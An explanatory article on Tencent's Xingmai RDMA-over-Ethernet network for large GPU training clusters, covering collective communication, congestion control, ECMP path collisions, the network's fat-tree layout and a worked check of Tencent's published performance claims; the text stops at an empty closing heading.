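# Xingmai, Tencent's RDMA network for large AI training clusters

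## Why AI training clusters need fast networks

Tencent, a Chinese internet company, uses a network called Xingmai (星脉) to link the GPUs in its AI training clusters. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and a large model needs thousands of them working on one job. Lu reports in *Tencent's quiet collaboration with DeepSeek enhances AI model performance* that Tencent began developing the network in 2022. Tencent unveiled it in June 2023 and upgraded it in July 2024. The upgraded version supports more than 100,000 GPUs in one cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent boosts 100,000 GPU-capable AI clusters with network optimization*. Xingmai runs on Ethernet, the technology that connects most ordinary data-centre machines. The main alternative is InfiniBand, a specialised network whose equipment comes mostly from Nvidia.

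The network goes by several names in English. At the launch, TechNode's *Tencent Cloud unveils high performance computing network* (2023) transliterated the Chinese name. Tencent's engineers translate 星脉网络 as "Astral Network" in the English abstract of *星脉网络* (Li, He and colleagues, May 2025), a Chinese-language paper. (The Chinese abstract mentions more than 100,000 GPUs, but the English one has "over 10 000", evidently a slip.) Four of the paper's five authors, Baojia Li, Chunzhi He, Yinben Xia and Zekun He, also worked on *Astral* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a longer account presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM. The shared name and authors leave little doubt that both papers concern Xingmai.

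Other translations are freer. Tencent Cloud's *Tencent Star Network*, an English digest of a company article, uses "Star Network". TechNode's *DeepSeek credits Tencent for major performance boost in open source framework DeepEP* (2025) uses "Starlink", though the network is unrelated to the satellites, and Lu uses "StarLake". "StarLake" is the most confusing because Star Lake is also the name of a Tencent server, which Lv (2023) reported in *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* two months before the network's launch.

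### What the GPUs exchange

*RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes training as a repeated cycle with three parts: a forward pass computes the model's error on a batch of data, a backward pass computes the gradients (how each parameter should change to reduce the error), and an optimizer step changes the parameters. Engineers divide this work among many GPUs, which have to combine their results several times in each cycle.

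In data parallelism, the simplest way to divide the work, each GPU holds a copy of the model and computes gradients from its own slice of the batch. Before the next step, the GPUs must sum their gradients and all receive the result, or their copies of the model would diverge. This exchange, called AllReduce, is one kind of collective communication, in which a whole group of GPUs takes part. A software library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or Tencent's TCCL, carries it out.

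A common way to sum gradients across N GPUs is to arrange the GPUs in a ring and cut the gradients into N pieces. The GPUs pass partial sums round the ring until each holds one finished piece, then pass the finished pieces round until every GPU has all of them. If the gradients come to M bytes, each GPU sends (N − 1)/N × M bytes in each of these two phases, or 2 × (N − 1)/N × M in total, which is the figure *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for AllReduce. With 10 gigabytes of gradients and a large N, each GPU sends close to 20 gigabytes in every training step, and adding GPUs does not reduce this amount.

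How long this takes depends on the network interface card, or NIC, which connects a server to the network. In Xingmai's published design, each GPU has its own NIC running at 400 gigabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so that is 50 gigabytes per second, and transferring the 20 gigabytes takes at least 0.4 seconds. A server has eight GPUs and eight NICs, for a total of 3.2 terabits, or 400 gigabytes, per second. Press reports sometimes mix up the units. Lv, for example, wrote "3.2 terabyte", which is eight times too much.

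GPUs inside a server communicate over Nvidia's NVLink, which Meng and colleagues put at 400 to 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. A 400-gigabit NIC carries 100 gigabytes per second counted the same way, so the link for traffic leaving the server is four to nine times slower.

Mixture-of-experts models add a second kind of exchange, called all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to many others at once. Some layers of these models consist of many sub-networks, the "experts", and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back.

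All-to-all is harder on a network than AllReduce. In production jobs on 128 GPUs at Meta, Gangidi and colleagues found that all-to-all traffic filled 65.6 megabytes of buffer in each switch next to the servers, compared with 13 megabytes for AllReduce. They concluded that AllReduce tolerates oversubscription, meaning less total bandwidth at the higher levels of the network, but all-to-all needs full bandwidth throughout. Meta's all-to-all traffic served recommendation models, but mixture-of-experts language models use the same full-mesh pattern. Meng and colleagues likewise say that conventional language models tolerate oversubscription but mixture-of-experts models need full bandwidth.

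### Why one slow link matters, and how much

An AllReduce ends when the last piece of the summed data arrives. Until then, at least one GPU lacks data it needs for the next step, and the others cannot run ahead of it for long. Araujo, Chow and colleagues, who built training networks at OpenAI and Microsoft, write in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) that the slowest transfer determines how long each round of communication lasts.

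This problem gets worse as clusters grow. Suppose a round consists of 10,000 transfers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of running late. About 63% of rounds (1 − 0.9999^10,000) will then contain at least one late transfer, so a network with excellent average performance can still delay most rounds. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a transfer hangs, every GPU in the job goes idle.

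The effect on the whole step depends on how much of it the GPUs spend waiting. Call that fraction f, the communication share. If the waiting time changes by a factor r and the computation stays the same, the new step time, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − f) + f × r

If a job spends 20% of each training step waiting for the network (f = 20%), a better network that halves the wait (r = 0.5) reduces the step time to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 of the original, a saving of 10%. Congestion that doubles the wait increases the step time to 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Even a network that removed the wait entirely could not reduce it below 0.8. The saving also depends on f. Cutting the wait to a tenth shortens the step by 18% if f is 20%, but by only 4.5% if f is 5%. A vendor's figure for faster communication is therefore of little use for estimating the saving unless f is known.

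GPUs can compute and communicate at the same time, so training software overlaps the two as much as it can. Meng and colleagues report that only about 15% of communication time does not overlap with computation. If a step has 1 second of computation and 0.4 seconds of transfers, the GPUs then wait 0.06 seconds, and f is under 6%. If the transfers slow to 0.8 seconds but only 0.34 seconds can still overlap with computation, the wait grows to 0.46 seconds, almost eight times as long, although the transfer time only doubled. So r in the formula has to be the change in waiting time, because the change in raw transfer speed can overstate or understate the effect.

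### Remote direct memory access

Fast links are of little use if the servers cannot keep up with them. In ordinary networking, a program passes its data to the operating system, which copies the data, runs it through several layers of software and sends it to the NIC. At the other end, the NIC puts the data in an operating system buffer, and the operating system then copies it to the receiving program. The copying uses processor time and adds delay.

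Remote direct memory access, or RDMA, lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving either operating system in the transfer. Grun (2010), in *Introduction to InfiniBand for End Users*, explains the mechanism. For a write it goes roughly like this:

1. The receiving program registers a block of its memory with its NIC and obtains a key for it.
2. It passes the block's address and the key to the sending program.
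3. The sending program places a work request on a queue that its NIC reads directly. The request names the data to send and the address to write to.
4. The sending NIC fetches the data from memory, cuts it into packets and transmits them.
5. The receiving NIC checks the key and writes the data straight into its final place.

The operating system helps set up the first step and keeps control of the address tables, so other programs cannot reach the memory. It is not involved in the later steps. An extension called GPUDirect RDMA applies the same procedure to GPU memory, so the data also bypasses the server's main processor.

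### InfiniBand and RoCE

Most RDMA traffic in AI clusters runs over either InfiniBand or RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). InfiniBand has its own adapters, cables and switches. RoCE keeps InfiniBand's way of handling messages but sends them through Ethernet switches. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes two versions of RoCE. RoCE v1 works only within a single local Ethernet network, while RoCE v2 wraps each message in standard internet headers (UDP and IP) so that ordinary routing equipment can forward it across a large data centre. Xingmai takes the RoCE approach, as did Meta, whose engineers wanted to reuse their existing Ethernet designs and tools and to buy from several vendors.

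Along with InfiniBand's message format, RoCE inherited its crude error recovery, which was designed on the assumption that packets would almost never go missing. *Revisiting Network Support for RDMA* (Mittal, Shpiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the scheme, known as go-back-N. If packet 5 fails to arrive, the receiver throws away packets 6, 7 and 8 even though they are intact, and the sender transmits everything again from 5 onwards. When damaged bits are the only cause of loss, this wastes very little bandwidth. *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (Hoefler, Roweth and colleagues, 2023) estimates the waste at 0.00013% on a fast three-level network. But go-back-N is a serious problem on conventional Ethernet, where a switch with a full buffer drops whatever arrives next.

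InfiniBand uses credits to prevent packets from being dropped because a buffer is full. The receiving end of each link grants credits for its free buffer space, and the sending end transmits only as much data as its credits cover.

RoCE networks usually get the same result with Priority Flow Control, or PFC. When a queue in a switch passes a threshold, the switch sends a pause frame to the device upstream, which stops transmitting until the queue drains. The switch must reserve buffer space for data already on its way, about 50 kilobytes per link at 400 gigabits per second with a round trip of one microsecond. Credit-based flow control needs a similar amount of buffer space.

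Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) is meant to make pauses rare. A switch marks packets when a queue starts to build, the receiver reports the marks to the sender, and the sender slows down. A mark shows only whether there is congestion, not how much, so the sender may need many round trips to find the right speed. Hoefler and colleagues call the scheme hard to configure in practice, and Meta's experience supports this. Meta (2024) stopped using the usual ECN-based control when it moved to 400-gigabit links and ran for over a year on PFC alone, with stable performance.

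### Collisions, congestion and spreading pauses

Large networks offer many equally short paths between two servers, and a switch must pick one for each flow of packets. The standard method, equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP), hashes five header fields: the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. This makes the choice of path effectively random. Thousands of small flows spread fairly evenly across the paths, but AI training produces few flows, each of which can use a NIC's full bandwidth. Gangidi and colleagues counted an average of four connections per GPU for AllReduce.

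If eight flows each take one of eight paths at random, the chance that no two share a path is 8!/8^8, or about 0.24%. When two full-speed flows share a link, each gets half the bandwidth and takes twice as long, and the other GPUs wait for them to finish. Meanwhile, other links in the network are idle.

Meta tried to avoid flow collisions by assigning fixed paths, but jobs that occupied only part of a rack loaded the links unevenly and lost 30% or more of their training performance in the worst cases. After a link failure, ECMP moved the affected flows onto links already in use, and the resulting collisions slowed the entire job. Meta doubled uplink capacity as an expensive stopgap. It later spread messages over more connections and had the switches hash an additional field, which improved AllReduce performance by up to 40% over plain ECMP.

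Better path selection cannot prevent all congestion. When many GPUs send to the same one, the final link to it fills up whichever paths the packets take. Pauses can then spread the congestion, because PFC stops a whole class of traffic at once. Hoefler and colleagues give the example of two flows on one link, where packets from a flow heading for a congested port fill the link's buffer. The resulting pause also stops the other flow, whose own path is clear. The paused devices fill up in turn and pause their neighbours, and if the routes form a loop, the network can deadlock. InfiniBand has some of the same problems, since congestion can back up through any network that does not drop packets.

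Tencent has seen this chain of events in production. Meng and colleagues describe a job in which most machines spent far longer on communication than expected, and some connections ran at less than half of their link's bandwidth. Probes measured delays of 0.6 microseconds at one hop and 179 and 266 microseconds at the next two. The switches there had sent far more pauses than normal. The engineers traced the cause to ECMP, whose poor path choices further upstream had overloaded a link downstream.

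Researchers disagree about whether RoCE needs pauses at all. Mittal and colleagues argued in 2018 that it does not. In their simulations, NICs that resent only the missing packets did 6% to 83% better without PFC than standard RoCE did with it. OpenAI and Microsoft now train frontier models on a network without PFC. Its protocol, Multipath Reliable Connection, scatters each flow's packets over many paths, and Araujo and colleagues switch PFC off. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sivaramu, Tootoonchian and Wang, 2026) specifies the protocol as an extension of RoCE v2. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that also scatters packets but keeps PFC. Tencent's 2025 papers describe a more conventional design. Li and colleagues call Xingmai a lossless network, and Meng and colleagues still rely on ECMP, with a central controller that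 moves flows to other paths after congestion appears.

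## The 2023 launch and the 2024 upgrade: what Tencent claimed

### From 100 gigabits to 3.2 terabits per server

Tencent Cloud's "Star Network" article describes the first version of Xingmai, which gave each eight-GPU server 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth and used the A800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The second version doubled the bandwidth to 3.2 terabits per second and used Nvidia's H800, also made for China. Tencent announced the H800 cluster in April 2023 and presented the network in June.

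Tencent Cloud's *Instance Specifications*, a list of the servers customers can rent, shows how much the bandwidth rose. The last column gives each chip's speed in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training.

| GPU | RDMA bandwidth per server (gigabits per second) | Per GPU | Trillion operations per second, per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 100 | 12.5 | 312 |
| A800 | 800 or 1,600 | 100 or 200 | 312 |
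| H800 | 3,200 | 400 | 989 |

Servers with the older V100 chip also had 100 gigabits per second of bandwidth. The highest figure on the list in February 2026 was still 3.2 terabits per second.

Tencent Cloud Developer's *Tencent Cloud's Next-Generation HCC High-Performance Computing Cluster for Large Model Training* claims that the H800 cluster has three times the performance of the previous generation. The chips alone could account for this, since an H800 does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as an A800. The network's bandwidth only doubled, so bandwidth per unit of arithmetic fell by more than a third. Other things being equal, GPUs in the newer cluster would spend a larger share of each training step waiting for data.

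### The drop from 35% to 3.7%

Tencent's most detailed early figures are for the 1.6-terabit version. Tencent Cloud reports that in tests on GPT-3 and T5-MoE (a mixture-of-experts model), communication overhead for AllReduce fell from 35% to 3.7%, each training step took 32% less time, and the cluster's effective computing power rose by 48%.

These figures are consistent with one another. Suppose a step used to take 100 seconds, with 65 seconds of computation and 35 of waiting. If the computation still takes 65 seconds and now makes up 96.3% of the step, the step takes 65/0.963 = 67.5 seconds. That is 32.5% less time, and the cluster completes 100/67.5 = 1.48 times as many steps per hour. The wait falls from 35 seconds to 2.5, a factor of 14.

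The 32% and the 48% can be calculated from the two percentages for communication, so they may not be separate measurements, and the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Tencent Cloud's summary gives no baseline for the 14-fold improvement, so it is unclear how much of it came from Xingmai's design. If the older servers had 100 gigabits per second, like Tencent's A100 servers, the raw bandwidth rose 16-fold, which is more than enough to explain the result. Any well-run network with 1.6 terabits per server should then have achieved something similar. Tencent attributes much smaller gains to software: about 40% for AllReduce from its TCCL library, and about 30% for all-to-all from using NVLink and the NICs together.

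The older servers more likely had 100 gigabits per second than 800, because Tencent also says that the 1.6-terabit network made AllReduce and all-to-all communication more than ten times faster. That is hard to get from 800 gigabits, where the bandwidth only doubled. A doubling could still explain the whole drop, though, because communication overlaps with computation. Suppose the transfers used to take 65 seconds and 30 of those overlapped with computation, leaving a wait of 35 seconds. With twice the bandwidth, the transfers would take 32.5 seconds, and if 30 still overlapped, the wait would be 2.5 seconds.

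### The headline claims of June 2023

At the launch, according to TechNode, Tencent said Xingmai increased GPU utilization by 40%, reduced the cost of training models by 30% to 60% and improved communication performance tenfold. TechNode's report, which cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr, gives no baseline for any of these figures. It also doesn't specify whether 40% means a relative increase (from 50% to 70%, say) or 40 percentage points.

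The claims are consistent with one another at the low end. If GPUs spend a third of each step waiting and the wait falls to a tenth of its former length, the step takes 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.7 times as long. A customer who pays by the GPU-hour then saves 30%, and the same GPUs do 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much useful work, close to a 40% relative gain in utilization. A third is also close to the 35% Tencent reported for the 1.6-terabit tests, so the launch figures may be rounded versions of those results.

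The 60% saving is harder to explain, because a tenfold improvement in communication would produce it only if GPUs spent two-thirds of each step waiting. Tencent has said that communication can take up to half of the time. At that share, a tenfold improvement would cut costs by 45%, and even eliminating the wait would cut them by only 50%. A 60% saving must include something besides faster communication, such as cheaper servers or better storage, unless the baseline was a job with an unusually slow network.

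Tencent was still using the tenfold figure in September 2025, when Li Qiang, a Tencent vice president, said that Xingmai could improve communication efficiency nearly tenfold (Zheng, *Tencent Cloud Is Now Fully Compatible With All Major China-Made Chips*, 2025). Li gave no baseline either. By then Tencent had announced a further 60% improvement in communication, which should have raised a factor of ten to at least 16. Either the baseline had changed or Tencent was repeating the old figure as a marketing claim.

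### What changed in Xingmai 2.0

Tencent announced Xingmai 2.0 in July 2024. Tom's Hardware reported that the upgrade made network communication 60% more efficient and the training of large language models 20% more efficient. Luo gives the same numbers in *Tencent unveils Xingmai 2.0*, but both articles draw on the South China Morning Post, so they do not corroborate each other.

The upgrade included new switches and optical modules, which convert electrical signals into light for fibre cables. Each server's bandwidth seems to have stayed the same. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Design and Architecture of Multi‑Million GPU Clusters for Large‑Scale AI Model Training*, a survey of Chinese GPU networks, lists eight 400-gigabit NICs per server for Xingmai 2.0, the same total as the 2023 H800 version. If Tencent measured the 60% gain against that version, the gain came from the switches or the software,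 not from faster server connections.

At the 2023 launch, Tencent called 3.2 terabits the highest communication bandwidth in the industry. Other companies soon matched it. Architects' Tech Alliance lists the same total per server for ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba.

The main software change was TiTa 2.0, a new version of Xingmai's transport protocol, which governs how data travels between NICs. Architects' Tech Alliance describes it as "end-to-end active congestion control" that also helps the network recover quickly from congestion. The usual ECN method responds only to queues that have already formed, while active control generally means setting sending rates in advance so that long queues do not form. This would help most when many GPUs send to the same one. It would help less with ECMP collisions, because rate control can keep a shared link's buffer from overflowing but cannot add bandwidth.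 Architects' Tech Alliance gives neither the algorithm nor any test of TiTa on its own, so TiTa's contribution to the 60% is unknown.

There is less sign of a change in TCCL. Tencent Cloud's *GPU 型实例安装 TCCL 说明*, an installation guide last updated in August 2024, a month after the upgrade, still covers TCCL 1.5 on A800 servers. TCCL extends the open-source code of Nvidia's NCCL and adds three things:

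- It combines the two ports of each NIC dynamically, to get the most out of both.
- It spreads flows across the network's paths to avoid congestion, a feature that Tencent calls Global Hash Routing.
- It takes the network's layout into account, so that data makes as few detours as possible. Customers who install TCCL as an NCCL plugin, the method Tencent recommends, have to do part of this themselves: they run a script that sorts their servers by position in the network, and must update the list whenever they add servers.

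Tencent Cloud expects TCCL to use about 50% more of the available bandwidth than NCCL does. That forecast is higher than the 40% in the "Star Network" article and the 25% that Li and colleagues reported in 2025. Tencent already offered TCCL with the first version of Xingmai, so TCCL's advantage over NCCL cannot explain an improvement from the first version to the second.

Tencent also promised easier operation. Luo reports that the upgrade cut the time to solve problems from days to minutes. The first version could already repair some failures automatically. According to Tencent Cloud, when a path failed, the network changed the input to the routing hash, which moved the traffic to a different path in less than a second. Automated configuration had also cut the time to set up a cluster from 19 days to 4.5. In September 2024, Tencent said it took one day to go from installing the machines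 to starting training, as reported in Huanqiu's *腾讯云发布AI infra品牌“腾讯云智算”* (2024).

### Do the 60% and the 20% fit together?

A 60% improvement in communication can produce a 20% improvement in training only if communication takes up enough of each training step. How much is enough depends on what Tencent meant by "efficiency". The 60% could mean that GPUs spend 60% less time waiting for communication, or that communication runs 1.6 times as fast, which cuts the wait by only 37.5%. Likewise, the 20% could mean 20% less time per step, or 20% more steps per hour, which is only 16.7% less time per step.

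Under the step-time formula, the upgrade saves f × (1 − r) of the step, where f is the share of step time spent on communication before the upgrade and r is 0.4 or 0.625. Setting this equal to the claimed saving gives f. For example, if waiting falls by 60% and step time falls by 20%, f is 0.2/0.6, or one-third.

| Meaning of "60%" | Meaning of "20%" | Communication share before | Communication share after |
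| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% less waiting | 20% less time per step | 33% | 17% |
| 60% less waiting | 20% more steps per hour | 28% | 13% |
| 1.6 times as fast | 20% less time per step | 53% | 42% |
| 1.6 times as fast | 20% more steps per hour | 44% | 33% |

Most of these starting shares are believable, and only the 53% exceeds Tencent's upper figure of 50%. A July 2024 draft report for the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, cites measurements in which several large models spent 20% to 50% of their training time on communication. Those measurements come from Google's TPUv4 chips, though the draft attributes them to Microsoft, so they show that such shares occur but don't confirm Tencent's figures.

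Tencent's other figures are harder to reconcile with a 20% gain. If communication was down to 3.7% of a step on the first version of Xingmai, even a perfect network could have saved only that 3.7% of the step time. Moving the same job to H800 servers would divide the computation time by 3.2 and the communication wait by 2. That raises the communication share to only about 6%, far below the 28% minimum that the 2024 claims require.

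Two months after the upgrade, Tencent said that communication took 6% of the time in a cluster of a thousand GPUs, half the industry level, according to Huanqiu. If the upgrade improved communication by 60%, the share before it would have been 9% to 14%, depending on the meaning of "60%", and the upgrade would have shortened each training step by about 3.5% to 8%. Cutting the share from the implied industry level of 12% to 6% would shorten a step by 6.4%, which is within that range.

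The most likely explanation is that Tencent measured different jobs. Communication takes up a larger share of training time in mixture-of-experts models, because of their all-to-all traffic, and often in larger clusters. A 20% gain is plausible for these jobs, but a customer training a conventional model on a thousand GPUs should expect a much smaller one.

### How many GPUs?

Tencent's figures for the size of a cluster also conflict. Tencent Cloud says the 1.6-terabit version supports up to 4,000 GPUs, extensible to 64,000. TechNode reported that Tencent's figure at the June 2023 launch was up to 100,000. In July 2024 the figure was over 100,000, which Tom's Hardware described as double the capacity of the network launched in 2023. But if the first version could already connect 100,000 GPUs, doubling its capacity would give 200,000.

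The doubling makes sense if the starting point was 64,000 GPUs. Architects' Tech Alliance puts a Xingmai 2.0 cluster at 16,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that makes 128,000 GPUs, which is twice 64,000 and also "over 100,000". The June 2023 figure of 100,000 would then not fit, but Tencent may have been describing a planned extension of the design or a configuration other than the 1.6-terabit one.

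All of these numbers are limits on what the network can connect, which a company can calculate without buying any GPUs. Xingmai uses a fat tree, a layered arrangement of switches. In the standard three-level version, which has no oversubscription, switches with k ports each can connect k³/4 NICs, because the bottom level has k²/2 switches and each uses half its ports for NICs. With 64-port switches, that is 65,536 NICs, or "64K" in computing shorthand, which may be where Tencent's 64,000 comes from.

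The 2023 and 2024 announcements gave no count of GPUs in operation. A figure for installed GPUs, also 128,000, appeared in 2025. The performance figures Tencent published in September 2024, two months after it announced support for more than 100,000 GPUs, came from much smaller clusters. Besides the 6% communication share, Huanqiu reports 0.16 failures a day in a cluster of a thousand GPUs, which Tencent called a third of the industry level. For the largest of these clusters, which had 10,000 GPUs, Tencent gave a storage figure. It said it could save a checkpoint (a copy of the model's state from which training can resume after a failure) in one minute.

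## The 2025 papers: how the network is built and what was measured

In two 2025 papers, Tencent engineers explain much of what the announcements left out. Meng and colleagues describe the network's layout, how it steers traffic and what went wrong in its first 18 months or so. Li and colleagues compare Tencent's communication software with Nvidia's.

### From one server to 524,288 GPUs

Xingmai has three levels of switches. Access switches connect to the servers, aggregation switches connect the access switches, and core switches connect the aggregation switches. Each switch has a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports at 400 gigabits per second. This capacity determines the size of the network.

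The smallest unit is a block of 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs. GPUs that hold the same position in their servers form a rail. Each GPU's 400-gigabit NIC has two 200-gigabit ports, which lead to two different access switches, so a block has 16 access switches, two for each of its eight rails. If a cable, an optical module or an access switch fails, the GPU keeps half its bandwidth instead of losing its connection, as it would with only one port, and the job can carry on.

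Each access switch receives 128 × 200 gigabits, or 25.6 terabits, from the servers. It has the same capacity going up, with one 400-gigabit link to each of 64 aggregation switches. Each aggregation switch has 64 ports facing down, which Tencent connects to access switches of a single rail, one in each block. A Pod can therefore have 64 blocks, or 65,536 GPUs.

The top level works in a similar way. Each Pod has 16 groups of 64 aggregation switches, two groups per rail, and each core switch connects to one aggregation switch in every group. This uses 16 of the core switch's 128 ports per Pod, so it can connect up to 8 Pods.

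| Level | Contents | GPUs | Switches that join it together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | 128 servers | 1,024 | 16 access switches |
| Pod | 64 blocks | 65,536 | 1,024 aggregation switches |
| Cluster | 8 Pods | 524,288 | 4,096 core switches |

The total of 524,288 GPUs equals 128³/4, the number the fat-tree formula gives for 128-port switches. Tencent's layout therefore connects the same number of GPUs as a standard fat tree, but it changes which GPUs are close together.

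Traffic between two GPUs on the same rail in a Pod passes through at most three switches (access, aggregation, access), and a rail has 8,192 GPUs. Traffic between GPUs on different rails passes through five switches, including one at the core level, even if their servers are in the same block. Communication software can avoid this detour. To send data from GPU 1 in one server to GPU 5 in another, it first moves the data over NVLink to GPU 5 in the same server, which then sends it along rail 5.

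Tencent first tried a second level that connected all the rails. With the same switches, each aggregation switch would need a link to all 16 access switches in a block, so its 64 ports would cover only four blocks, or 4,096 GPUs. This limit may explain the 4,000 GPUs of the 1.6-terabit version. Production statistics showed that most traffic stayed on its own rail because of the NVLink shortcut, so the links between rails brought little benefit. They also worsened hash polarization, in which successive switches hash flows in related ways, crowding some paths and leaving others idle.

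### How Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta build theirs

Large AI companies face similar network problems. *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models*, by Zhai, Cao and colleagues at Alibaba, lists uneven load, competition between jobs and sensitivity to failures among the main challenges. The published designs handle these problems differently. The table is based on Meng and colleagues' account of their competitors' networks, so it reflects Tencent's view.

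| Company | GPUs | Levels that keep rails separate | Bandwidth at the core level | Access switches per NIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 65,536 per Pod, 524,288 in all | Access and aggregation | Full | Two |
| Alibaba | 15,000 per Pod | Access | Reduced | Two |
| ByteDance | 10,000 | None | Reduced | One |
| Meta | 32,000 | None | Reduced | One |

The sizes are not directly comparable because Tencent's 524,288 is a design limit, while ByteDance's figure is for the production system that Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2024) present in *MegaScale*. The comparison is also out of date. A schedule of recorded sessions from the University of Mauritius (2026) lists a paper by Meta's engineers, *Connecting 100K+ GPUs*, at the SIGCOMM conference in August 2026.

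The other three companies oversubscribe the core level because they saw little demand for bandwidth there, and saving ports at that level lets them connect more GPUs. Tencent provides full bandwidth there for two reasons. First, it is a cloud provider whose customers rent more or fewer GPUs as their needs change, which leaves free GPUs scattered across Pods. Full bandwidth makes it matter less where a job runs. Second, mixture-of-experts models are becoming more popular, and their all-to-all traffic reaches the core level more often than AllReduce traffic does.

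Meng and colleagues also discuss a "rail-only" design from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, which has no links between rails. All traffic between rails must therefore use NVLink inside a server, which adds overhead, particularly for all-to-all communication. Xingmai keeps the core level as a second route for this traffic.

### What happens to a congested flow

Flows can still collide when there is full bandwidth at every level, because ECMP can put two of them on the same link. Tencent's remedy uses the UDP source port, one of the five header fields that switches hash to choose a path. The sender can change the port number without changing the packets' destination, and the new number usually leads to a different path.

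A flow that runs into congestion goes through these steps:

1. Before it starts, the system picks a source port that spreads the flows between its two endpoints evenly over the available paths. This is possible because most switch chips use linear hashes: flipping certain bits of the port shifts the result in a known way, whatever the other fields contain.
2. The flow meets another one, from a different pair of endpoints, on the same link. The first step could not prevent this, since it considers only one pair at a time.
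3. A queue builds up, and the switch marks packets and counts the marks. The system collects these counts every five seconds.
4. The switches report the congestion to a central controller, which simulates the hash with the same algorithm that the switches use. It can therefore calculate which path each flow will take with any given port.
5. The controller assigns new source ports to the congested flows, and the change takes effect in the next round of collective communication.

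One pass is not always enough. In Tencent's measurements, the number of marks fell and stabilised after several reassignments.

With a five-second collection interval, two colliding flows may run at half speed for several seconds before anything changes. That delay is acceptable for a collision that would otherwise last for hours. The method suits training because the same GPUs exchange data in every step, but it cannot do much about short bursts or about many GPUs sending to one.

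Scattering each flow's packets over many paths, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, would avoid most of these collisions in the first place. Meng and colleagues give three reasons for keeping ECMP:

- **Diagnosis.** Each flow has a fixed path, so engineers can trace a slow connection to a particular switch. Tencent's diagnostic tools depend on this and would need a substantial redesign.
- **Hardware.** Scattered packets arrive out of order. Some of Tencent's older NICs cannot handle that at all, and newer ones can do so for ordinary RDMA writes but not for "write with immediate", a variant common in language-model workloads.
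- **Failures.** When a link breaks, only the flows on that link suffer.

The hardware reason is the most convincing, though it will weaken as Tencent replaces its NICs. The failure argument is weaker for training than it looks, because one broken path can stall an entire job. Containing a failure mainly protects the other jobs in the cluster, though that matters to a cloud provider.

Tencent has continued to work on ECMP. Its engineers wrote *Unlocking ECMP Programmability for Precise Traffic Control*, which appears in the proceedings of a 2025 USENIX networking conference. At least three of them also worked on *Astral*.

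### What Tencent measured

Li and colleagues tested the controller, which they call the global optimized router, together with TCCL. Compared with Nvidia's NCCL, the combination delivered 25% more collective communication bandwidth and avoided 80% of the congestion caused by colliding flows. The tests ran on Tencent's clusters, but the abstract does not give the number of GPUs. Since the comparison covers the whole system, some of the 25% may come from the controller rather than TCCL.

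With 25% more bandwidth, a transfer takes 1/1.25 = 0.8 times as long. In Tencent's 2024 figure for a thousand GPUs, a job spends 6% of each step waiting. If waiting time shrinks in proportion to transfer time, that job would take 1.2% less time, and a job that spends a third of its time waiting would take almost 7% less.

Meng and colleagues ran all-to-all communication on about 1,000 GPUs, first within one Pod and then across 32 Pods. Throughput was 19% to 37% lower across Pods. Traffic between Pods passes through more switches, each of which hashes again to choose a path, and queues grew long enough for switches to mark packets even with Tencent's improved ECMP. The published design has only eight Pods, so the 32 in this test must have been smaller. If they belonged to the earlier layout, the drop in throughput could be different in the current one.

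Another experiment reduced the bandwidth at the core level. All-to-all performance fell by up to 52%, but training performance fell by at most 3%, because most communication overlaps with computation. The step-time formula gives a rough idea of how little waiting there was. Losing 52% of throughput makes a transfer take 1/0.48 = 2.1 times as long. If the waiting time also grew by a factor of 2.1 and training slowed by 3%, the GPUs had been waiting for just under 3% of each step. (Both losses are maximums and may come from different runs.)

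Meng and colleagues give neither prices nor the degree of oversubscription that caused the 3% loss, so it is unclear whether full bandwidth is worth its cost. With a quarter of the bandwidth at the top, a full-size cluster would need 1,024 core switches instead of 4,096, and about 393,000 fewer links, each with an optical module at both ends. But 3% of the cluster's 524,288 GPUs is almost 16,000 GPUs.

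The best evidence for efficiency at scale comes from production training of a mixture-of-experts version of Hunyuan, Tencent's language model. Performance rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, falling only 0.6% short at 8,000 GPUs. This is a good result, especially because mixture-of-experts models put a heavy load on the network.

But 8,000 GPUs fill only eight of the 64 blocks in a Pod, so a job of that size can run entirely within one Pod. A single job on 100,000 GPUs, the scale that Tencent advertised in 2024, would need at least two Pods, and neither paper reports such a job. The 0.6% loss is therefore a poor guide to performance at that scale. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, it would exceed 7% at 100,000. It could also grow much more slowly, particularly if the software kept all-to-all traffic within each Pod and sent only less demanding traffic between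 them.

Some problems also appear only in jobs above a certain size. One of Tencent's 8,000-GPU jobs kept hanging, with nothing unusual in the error logs, and the fault disappeared whenever engineers tried to reproduce it with fewer GPUs. Several dozen experts spent 26 hours replacing and rebooting machines in batches before the hangs stopped. The cause was a particular version of an Nvidia driver.

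### What Tencent had installed

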